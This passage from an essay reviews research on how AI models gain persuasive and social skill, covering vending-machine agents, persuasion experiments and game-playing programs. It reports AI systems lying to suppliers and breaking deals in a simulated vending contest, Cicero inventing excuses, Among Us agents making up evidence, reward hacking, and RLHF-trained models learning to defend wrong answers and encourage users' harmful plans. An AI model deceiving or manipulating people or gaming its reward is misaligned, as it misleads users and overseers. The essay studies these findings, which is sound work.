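Eagerness to please doesn't explain everything, though. One customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. An assistant eager to please should have accepted immediately, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius also sold below cost less often once it could see the cost, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem. The false vote count may also have had little to do with kindness. Claudius had no easy way to check it,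 and a model that learns from documents may learn to treat what it reads as true unless something contradicts it.

Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the prompts together in the second phase, so we can't separate their effects. But the success of stronger prompts suggests that much of the generosity came from the model's default manner rather than a lack of ability. Similarly, GPT-4.5 could pass for a person once someone told it how.

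### How far have newer models closed the gap?

Andon Labs thinks it has closed the gap for vending machines. In June 2026 its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune, speaking of the machine at Anthropic, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson has an interest in these projects succeeding and offered no comparison with a human operator. But a test by about 25 Fortune journalists supports the claim that newer systems are harder to fool. One journalist had Claude forge a letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues and presented a request as official. The agent, Vendo, rejected it, whereas Claudius had believed a vote count on one employee's word.

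Vendo coped less well with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then rushed to order everything the night before the event. Petersson said it handles a single task very well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

Newer models can also be ruthless. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test from Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and faces delays and suppliers that may try to exploit it. In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements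 and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

Opus 5 is also an assistant, so assistant training does not necessarily make a model a pushover. Some models also lie outright, though the impostors in *Among Us* mostly did not. But the rivals here were other models, and deceiving them repeatedly paid off. Real suppliers who had been lied to might stop answering or warn others. It is also unclear whether Opus 5 was new to this kind of work, because after the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic had raised the possibility of rewarding models in training for sound business decisions.

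Shops with staff and walk-in customers have gone worse. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a three-year lease in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. It had not made a profit by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and had to email every employee to ask someone to come in. Two visiting doctors exchanged emails with it for about two weeks to buy two mugs, which arrived broken.

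A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona has similar trouble. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

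The losses alone do not prove that the models are worse shopkeepers than people, because a person might also fail to make a living from a shop that sells candles and art prints, and Andon Labs says it never expected Luna to make a profit. Luna's handling of its staff is clearer evidence. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Petersson thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

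## Does the skill come from pretraining or from later training?

Companies usually change a chatbot's pretraining and post-training together, so comparing two commercial models rarely shows which stage made one more persuasive. Isolating the cause requires models that share one stage and differ in the other. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the best such collection so far in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*. In three preregistered experiments, 19 models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments involved 42,357 people, who are counted as 76,977 participants because some took part more than once.

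### Ten base models with the same chat training

Ten of the models began as publicly downloadable base models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. Because base models are poor at conversation, the researchers fine-tuned all ten on the same 100,000 general conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. They added nothing meant to make the models persuasive. The table gives each model's persuasive effect in the first experiment and its pretraining compute as a multiple of the smallest model's.

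| Base model (parameters) | Pretraining computing | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 1 | 1.24 |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | 4 | 1.68 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 8 | 3.07 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 23 | 5.44 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 47 | 4.89 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 100 | 5.24 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 107 | 7.35 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 180 | 6.26 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 875 | 7.95 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 5,063 | 8.70 |

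Among models with this chat training, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). The largest model had about 3.7 tenfold increases over the smallest, so at that rate it should have scored 6.8 points higher, and the actual difference was 7.5. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the commercial models, the gain per tenfold increase was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13).

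What a model gained from the chat data evidently depended on what it had learned before, so the chat data alone cannot explain the skill. After training on the same 100,000 conversations, the smallest Qwen was still almost unable to persuade anyone, but the largest Llama matched GPT-4o, which scored 8.43 in the same experiment after all of OpenAI's post-training.

It is less clear that pretraining taught the larger models anything specific to persuasion. An earlier study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), had 24 models write 720 standalone messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The models ranged from about 70 million parameters up to GPT-4, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of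 their size or smaller. The larger models' advantage seemed to come entirely from writing coherently and staying on topic.

Holding a conversation is harder than writing one message, and a small model has more chances to lose track of what was said. Some of the rise in the table may therefore reflect general competence, which many tasks besides persuasion require. Larger models also know more, and these models persuade mostly with facts.

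In both studies the returns to size were logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the computing by the same factor. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, each extra point takes about three and a half times as much computing as the one before, so a developer who wants a more persuasive model will soon look for a method that needs less computing.

### What a different post-training is worth

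OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as models of equal scale that differ only in post-training, and the March version was 3.50 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computing, the same gain from pretraining would take 3.50 / 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times the computing.

That figure is very rough. Given the interval around the 1.59 estimate, it could be from about 44 to about 1,900 times. The 3.50-point difference also includes conversations in which a second model helped choose GPT-4o's replies. Without that help, the two versions scored 11.8 and 8.6 points, a gap equivalent to about 100 times the computing. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains its models, so outsiders can only infer that only the post-training changed.

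The paper concludes from results like these that persuasive power in the near future is likely to come more from post-training and prompting than from larger models. That forecast is reasonable for the next few points, but it doesn't explain much about where the first eight came from. The March version's lead over the August version was largest when the models were prompted to give information. With that prompt, the March version made more than 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. OpenAI's new post-training may have made GPT-4o more likely to give large numbers of facts that it had mostly learned in pretraining.

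Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen allows a comparison with less guesswork, because the company publishes both the base model and its own chat version. The chat version scored 8.68 points, while the same base model trained only on 100,000 generic conversations from UltraChat scored 6.26. The gap of 2.4 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. Alibaba's post-training therefore added something useful for persuasion that the UltraChat conversations did not, although the model achieved nearly three-quarters of the effect without it.

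### Training a model to persuade

As far as outsiders know, none of the post-training described so far was meant to make models more persuasive. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters specifically to persuade, using two methods separately and together.

The first method was to fine-tune the Llamas to imitate persuasive conversations. To find these, the researchers predicted each earlier participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and politics. They excluded conversations with the weakest models, selected the quarter in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the Llamas on about 9,000 of these. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23).

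Imitation may have failed because the conversations being copied succeeded largely by luck, and the same may be true of the Zurich researchers' model that copied winning Reddit comments. If the quality of the persuader's messages accounted for 5% of the variation in how much people changed their views (an invented figure), the quarter of conversations that changed views most would be only about 0.28 standard deviations above average in quality. A model that imitated them perfectly would barely improve.

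The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that read a conversation in progress and predicted how persuasive it would be. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations with known results. At each turn, a Llama wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The method added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3. It raised the small Llama from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o.

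The reward model only chose among replies that the Llama had already written, without changing the Llama's parameters, so the small model must have been capable of more persuasive conversation than it usually produced. However, it could not pick out its own best replies. The reward model that did this was a version of GPT-4o trained on the results of tens of thousands of conversations, which makes it less surprising that the Llama matched GPT-4o.

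Using a reward model to choose among 12 replies helps more when the replies vary more in quality. If their quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the chosen reply will be better than average by about 1.63*rσ*. A model that writes much the same reply every time has a small *σ* and gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues use this to explain why the reward model added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, whose post-training may have made their replies more uniform.

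### What the persuasive models did differently

In these experiments, as in the later contest with debaters, models were more persuasive when they made more claims. Across eight prompted strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced, and 75% among models with commercial post-training.

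Claims account for little of what the reward model added, however. It increased the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would be worth about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. The estimate of 0.30 comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to individual replies. Even so, the reward model seems to have favoured replies that were better in some other way, perhaps because they suited what the person had just said. The rest of the gain is the best place in the data to look for any social skill the Llama models had beyond reciting facts.

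Comparing the prompts gives an idea of how much the models' persuasiveness depended on instructions. When the prompt said only to be as persuasive as possible, the effect was 8.34 points. The best prompt, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, raised it to 10.60, so almost four-fifths of that effect needed no advice from the researchers. Two techniques that human canvassers use did worse than the bare instruction: deep canvassing, which starts with careful listening, and moral reframing, which ties the issue to the listener's values. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for people, who may come across as more empathetic than an AI does.

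Giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers provided the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments details such as age, education and political party. They included this information in prompts, in the imitation data and in the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), and no version gained more than one point. The information may have been mostly redundant, since people reveal much about their views in a nine-minute conversation. But the result fits poorly with the idea that these models persuade by reading individuals closely.

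The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% as more accurate than not. Its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows how various changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
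|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March version instead of August | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, with Llama | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive dialogues, with Llama | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling the largest Llama to invent evidence | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. The largest Llama became no more persuasive when the prompt told it to make things up, and conditions with more false claims did no better after adjusting for the total number of claims. More likely, a model under pressure to produce many claims runs out of well-documented ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 15.9 points in the conversations that combined the most effective model, prompt and training. Those conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

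### Can later training teach something new?

Choosing among a model's replies cannot give it an ability it lacks, but training that changes its parameters might. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied when such training does this. They used two tasks whose answers a program could check: quoting a film exactly and solving a competition mathematics problem.

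When the models received a reward only for complete success, how much they improved depended on how often they succeeded before training. One Qwen model went from producing the quotation 3.5% of the time to 99.9%. A smaller one started at 0.5% and reached only 10%. A third model never produced the quotation, so it never received a reward and learned nothing.

The model that had reached 10% got to nearly 50% when it also earned partial credit for coming close to the quotation. On the mathematics problem, a Qwen model that stalled at about 10% with all-or-nothing rewards reached 92% when it earned credit for each correct step. Some of its solutions combined steps in ways that Clay and colleagues had not shown it.

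Preference training is closer to partial credit than to pass-or-fail grading, because the reward model gives every answer a score. It could therefore build up a way of talking that the base model hardly ever shows. Clay and colleagues' tasks had one right answer and no listener, so their results show only that this is possible. That is still reason enough to reject the common assumption that post-training can only bring out what pretraining has already taught.

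### A smaller experiment with the opposite result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) compared stages of training directly in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* and found almost the reverse of the *Science* results. Training by imitation increased persuasiveness, and training on preferences added nothing further.

The researchers began with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and first trained it on web pages that promoted conspiracy theories, to stop it from refusing. Even a version already altered to refuse less often would answer the instruction to write persuasively with "I can't help with this kind of request." They then used supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments from a dataset that Anthropic had published. Finally, they used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization to train the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which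 had shifted a reader's rating more than the other.

The researchers then assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Some texts came from the model after one of the three stages, some came from GPT-4, and others were neutral. Effect sizes here, written *d*, are differences measured in standard deviations.

| Source of the text | Average change in opinion (study's own scale) | Comparison |
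|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 | – |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 | – |
| The same, after training on persuasive text | 0.178 | *d* = 0.30 against the previous stage |
| The same, after preference training | 0.185 | *d* = 0.03 against the previous stage (could be chance) |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 | *d* = −0.01 against neutral text (could be chance) |

Model size cannot fully explain the conflict with the larger study, which also trained a Llama of 8 billion parameters. The difference between the comparison models is a better explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues added imitation training to a Llama that could already hold a conversation and had instructions to persuade. It already moved people by about 6 points, so it had little to gain from more examples. Dalmiere and colleagues added imitation training to a model that had last been trained to write like a conspiracy website.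 In that earlier training, the instructions were to give an opinion, whereas in the next stage they were to make the user's text more persuasive. The gain of 0.30 could come from learning to do the task at all, or from unlearning the habits of conspiracy blogs.

The format may also matter. A polished style probably helps more in a static text than in conversation, and imitation is a good way to learn a style.

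The two tests of preferences also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model judged new replies to the actual listener during the conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues' model learned from fixed pairs of arguments from the same dataset as its previous stage, so it may have had little left to learn from them. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that failing to find a difference between the two stages does not prove they are equally persuasive.

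The result for GPT-4 is the hardest to believe. The neutral texts were single sentences that stated the position, such as "The penny should stay in circulation." GPT-4 was given the reader's personal details and wrote a full argument, yet it was apparently no more persuasive than those sentences. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6 points compared with a control group. In Dalmiere and colleagues' own supplementary analysis, GPT-4 did better than the neutral text among people with low, middling and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with identical averages. Their study was also not preregistered, and its data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis, so the much larger *Science* study deserves more weight where the two disagree.

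We can't learn much about pretraining from either result. Dalmiere and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained as an assistant, so even their least-trained model was very different from a base model.

### Who wrote the chat data?

The ten models with identical chat training all learned from conversations written by another chatbot, though they look like the closest thing to pretraining alone. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which introduced this chat data as UltraChat, reports that two copies of ChatGPT wrote the conversations, with one playing the user and the other replying.

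OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences, so people's judgements had already shaped the replies that the Qwen and Llama models learned to imitate. A model that copies warm, orderly and confident writing may pick up those qualities without receiving human feedback itself. Hackenburg and colleagues removed refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model" from the data, but they could not remove ChatGPT's manner. Since manner can affect persuasion, we can't credit all of the largest Llama's 8.7 points to pretraining.

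All ten models copied the same data, so ChatGPT's influence does not explain why the largest was seven times as persuasive as the smallest, except to the extent that larger models copy better. Training also went through the 100,000 conversations only once and adjusted a comparatively small set of added parameters. Such light training seems adequate for teaching a tone and a format but poorly suited to teaching thousands of facts about British housing or defence policy. The content of the arguments therefore probably came from pretraining, while the delivery may owe a good deal to ChatGPT's human raters.

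Second-hand feedback about which answers people liked is very different from practice at persuasion. But a model could have learned the skill from that feedback, so the lack of practice doesn't show that the skill came from ordinary text.

Even pretraining may now expose a model to chatbot writing, which has become more common on the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1 models both appeared more than a year later, so their pretraining text may have included some of it. The table's measure of computing also combines the number of parameters with the amount of text, and the two families were trained on different text. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of more training text from the effect of more capacity to remember it.

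### A base model with only examples to follow

The most direct test would use a base model, which has had no chat training. Researchers could give it a few transcripts in which one person tries to persuade another, followed by the start of a new conversation, and let it continue as the persuader. Software would cut off each reply where the model began to write the listener's next line. None of the experiments in *Science* tested a model this way.

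An experiment from December 2021 partly answers this question, although it tested articles instead of conversations. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, used GPT-3 davinci, a base model that OpenAI had pretrained but not taught to follow instructions. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so neither training on human preferences nor imitation of a preference-trained chatbot can explain the results.

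The researchers collected six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that probably had links to Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects, and GPT-3 wrote three new articles. In a preregistered survey, 8,221 Americans said whether they agreed with claims like the one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

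| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that failed to make the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |

Unselected articles from GPT-3, a base model, raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, 83% of the 23.0-point increase from the propagandists' articles. When Goldstein and colleagues improved the prompt and kept only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the propagandists' articles. The 52.7% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same survey results to choose the best articles.

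This is the strongest evidence covered here that ordinary text can teach a model to persuade. GPT-3 had only its pretraining text and three examples to draw on, with no feedback from people, no training aimed at persuasion and no earlier attempts at the task.

However, the task was easy. Most readers presumably knew little about medical supplies in Syria, and an article that simply states a claim as news may convince many of them. GPT-3 also got the central claim from its prompt. The human-written originals were a modest benchmark, since they contained typing and grammatical errors and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. The experiment did not test whether GPT-3 could respond to a particular person.

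Even so, a single message in the *Science* experiments was about two-thirds as persuasive as a whole conversation. If a modern base model could write messages as persuasive as a chatbot's, only the remaining third of a conversation's effect would clearly require an ability to converse, and some of that ability may also come from pretraining.

The missing test would be cheap by the standards of this research. Researchers could compare three versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model: one given only examples in its prompt, one fine-tuned on UltraChat, and Alibaba's own. A fourth version, fine-tuned on conversations written entirely by people, would show how much ChatGPT's style had contributed. If opinions varied about as much as they did in the *Science* experiments, roughly 800 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference.

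If the version with only examples came close to the 6.3 points that UltraChat produced, human preferences would have contributed little to that result. A score near zero would be harder to interpret, because a base model can ramble or change the subject for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The study would also need to ask participants whether their partner had stayed on topic and argued for the right side, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in two of their three experiments.

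## What does practice add to a model's social skill?

As far as outsiders know, no model in the persuasion contests had learned from the results of its own attempts, so the contests cannot show how much practice would have helped. Researchers have trained other models by having them practise negotiation, bluffing and role-play, nearly always against other programs. Some tested the same model with and without that training.

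### Cicero practised its moves but not its messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once. Promises aren't binding, but a player without allies rarely does well. In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first program to play the full game, including negotiation in ordinary English, at a human level.

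*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) reports that Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

Cicero had two main parts, trained in different ways. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the messages. It was pretrained on internet text and then fine-tuned on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. It did not learn from the results of its own messages, because simulating conversations during training would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. The other part, a planner, chose the moves. It learned to evaluate positions partly through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself.

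The planner also gave the language model moves to propose. Experts rated 37% of messages as notably good when the model had a plan and 29% when it had only the state of the board, so part of its apparent skill with words came from having sensible moves to suggest.

Self-play alone would not have been enough. An earlier program that learned Diplomacy without human data was superhuman in two-player versions but did poorly with several human players, because it had not learned the conventions that human allies expect. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore penalised their planner for straying from human behaviour. In simplified form, the probability of a move *a* is proportional to

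τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where τ(*a*) is how often people would make the move, *Q*(*a*) is its expected value, and *λ* sets how closely to follow people. Suppose people choose a safe move 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time, and the bold move is worth one point more. With *λ* at 5, the formula gives the bold move a probability of 23%, close to the human rate. With *λ* at 0.5, it gives 65%.

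Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, concluded that Cicero's strength came from its strategy. They ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The copies won 20 games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 by luck alone. They also controlled more territory on average than people who played the same country.

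To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiations began. A suggestion succeeded if the other player had not planned the move but then made it. People persuaded other people 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because the players knew they would face a program and became good at recognising it. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did by an automated count.

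Cicero's messages made little difference when it played only against itself. In 180 such games, the most useful kind of message gained a player 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games did, and that difference could be chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8. But copies of the same program can predict one another, so they have less need to talk than people do.

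Cicero was thus better than people at choosing moves, which it had practised, and worse at writing messages, which it had only learned to imitate. This agrees with the sceptics' view that social skill requires trials, but practice wasn't the only difference between the two skills. Moves are much easier to simulate and score than messages, and the language model was small even for 2022.

Imitation was enough to teach Cicero to lie. *AI Deception* (2023) documents several of its lies, although its makers had tried to keep it honest. After it was offline for ten minutes, Cicero told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Its planner chose only moves, so it presumably learned this kind of excuse from the human messages it was trained on.

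Practice contributed new strategies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes what Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, learned from Diplodocus, a Meta program for the version of the game without messages. Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, although Germany traditionally relies on armies. Zijlstra adopted some of its ideas but still avoids the full German opening, considering it too dependent on a single alliance.

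*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, without being trained for it. This doesn't mean the models can beat people. The paper cites an earlier test on other strategic games in which no model matched human players and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play, but those models are now well out of date. Other researchers have continued to train models on the moves alone. *DipLLM* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a language model to play the version without messages.

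### Learning to find the impostor

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues gave a model practice at talking as well as acting in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In their version of *Among Us*, four crew members do tasks in a grid of rooms while an impostor tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote one player out. The researchers used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and gave it no examples of people playing.

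The crew learned from three signals. The first came from winning games and completing tasks. The second trained them to name the impostor correctly during discussions, which the researchers call listening. The third, for speaking, rewarded each message by how much it raised the crew's combined belief that the true impostor was guilty. For example, if three survivors put that probability at 20%, 30% and 40% before a message and at 40%, 50% and 50% afterwards, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.5.

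The untrained model and a version with 7 billion parameters each won fewer than 20% of their games. Training only on success in the game raised the win rate considerably, and using all three signals doubled it again. The crew still won 51 to 56% of games after several rounds in which impostors trained to beat them.

Most of the gain from the two extra signals came from listening, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. The trained crew accused suspects directly and cited evidence, which they sometimes made up to get the right player ejected. The untrained model had much to learn besides social skill, such as how to do its tasks and when to report a body.

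*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also found that practice improves a model's reading of other players more reliably than its influence over them. The researchers first rewarded models only for winning. In Avalon, where a hidden minority tries to sabotage the majority's missions, the win rate rose from 23% to 39%. In Werewolf it peaked at 88%, then fell back to 38%. There was no lasting improvement in several other games.

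Training aimed at identifying hidden roles worked much better. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at identifying who was on which side in Avalon from 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, training raised the model's score for naming the wolves, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.42 to 0.53 when measured after one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when measured after three. The model had apparently learned to use evidence as it accumulated. The models also learned to influence votes, but this depended more on a reward for that exact effect and on a structured setting. The paper is clearly a draft, since one of its curves is a placeholder for an unfinished training run, but the improvement in identifying roles appears in several families of models.

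A win or loss at the end of a long game gives little indication of which messages helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, describe the same difficulty in training persuaders on simulated persuadees. They turn the persuadee's changing beliefs into rewards during the conversation, much as Sarkar and colleagues did. This is easy in a simulation, where the software can check a listener's belief after every message and, in a hidden-role game, has a record of who is guilty. With real people, the trainer would have to keep interrupting the conversation to ask what they believe.

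### Practising with a script and a judge

SOTOPIA is a collection of role-played scenes in which two characters have private goals, such as a buyer and a seller who want different prices. Another language model scores each character from 0 to 10 on how well they achieved their goal.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used these scenes to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. First, the model imitated conversations that GPT-4o had held with itself. GPT-4o then reviewed finished conversations and estimated how much each line had helped the speaker achieve their goal, maintain the relationship and find things out. A reward model learned to predict these estimates, and Qwen practised writing lines that the reward model would score highly.

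On the hardest scenes, the average goal score rose from 6.76 after imitation to 7.81 after practice. In a separate comparison, with GPT-4o as the conversation partner, the trained Qwen scored 7.17 and GPT-4o 6.97. Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen did more than copy GPT-4o. Qwen still benefited from the judgement of GPT-4o, which had the advantage of judging each conversation after it had ended.

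Practice with a crude reward, which gave every line in a conversation the same credit, lowered the score to 5.61, well below that of imitation alone. Even with the better reward, the trained model kept its character's secrets less well than the imitator did across all the scenes (−0.61 against −0.09, on a scale from −10 to 0). Keeping secrets was not among the three things this reward measured.

In 2026, several teams tried to improve on this method. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had one model play both characters and learn from how the whole conversation turned out. The trained model did moderately better than both the untrained Qwen and the version by Yu and colleagues on the scores it was trained to raise, and much better on separate scores for skills such as seeking compromise. In one scene, it suggested fried chicken tonight and a salad bar tomorrow to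 a health-conscious friend. But GPT-5 both supplied the rewards and judged the results. The team also reports reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its trainers did not want.

*SocialRL* (2026) also trains on whole dialogues, because scoring each line separately misses how an early remark affects what happens later. *SAVOIR* (2026) instead tries to divide the credit more fairly among lines. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) reports a goal score 7.32% higher than GPT-4o's, a modest lead over a two-year-old model.

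### Would the gains carry over to people?

Yu and colleagues argue that their model acquired real social skill, because it improved with every conversation partner and judge they tried. But how much it improved depended heavily on the partner (see the table of goal scores on the hardest scenes).

| Conversation partner | Imitation only | After practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.91 | 7.39 | 1.48 |
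| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 6.88 | 7.64 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 6.00 | 6.38 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.54 | 6.71 | 0.17 |

The gain was largest when the partner was GPT-4o, whose conversations had supplied the training examples, and it almost disappeared with Claude. That suggests the model had partly learned how to handle one kind of partner. The experiment can't show whether people would respond more like GPT-4o or Claude, because no people took part in the conversations. They only rated them afterwards. Human raters scored the new model 0.48 points higher than one trained with an earlier method, while GPT-4o as judge scored it 0.97 points higher. Human raters also judged the trained players of Zhang and colleagues to be more strategic and persuasive, again without playing against them.

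Practice among programs can also produce habits that don't work with anyone else. When all the crew members in *Among Us* trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during discussions and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. They won almost every game this way, but the strategy would have failed if the impostor had kept quiet or a human crew member had talked. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by keeping one crew member's behaviour fixed. They also had to stop the models' messages from drifting out of English into random tokens.

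The self-play program that did badly with human Diplomacy players had a similar problem. Bakhtin and colleagues avoided it with Cicero, but they needed data from about 125,000 human games. In that case simulation did lead to success with real people, but Cicero had to learn by imitation the conventions it could not learn through self-play.

### When the reward is approval

The researchers in these experiments wanted their models to get better at dealing with others. Two 2024 studies found that models can also learn to influence people when their trainers reward them only for approval.

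In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. People then checked the models' work from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

The training barely improved accuracy, but people approved of the model's work more often. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The model had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by citing selective or invented evidence. This persuasive skill carried over to real people, although the model had practised only on an artificial judge.

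Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut the passages so short that the model could not have answered 86 to 88% of the questions, and that the reward models had not seen the passages at all. Under those conditions, a model can improve its score only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the study's three setups and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design.

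The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. It weakens the finding that practice made a model more convincing less, because the human checkers accepted more wrong answers afterwards, whatever caused the model to learn this. Together, the two results suggest that models learn to be convincing instead of correct when the judge cannot tell the difference. Such judges include listeners who cannot check a persuader's facts during a conversation.

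Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on feedback from simulated users, like the thumbs up or down in a chatbot app. Within a few rounds, the model learned to win approval by hiding its failures and encouraging users in harmful plans.

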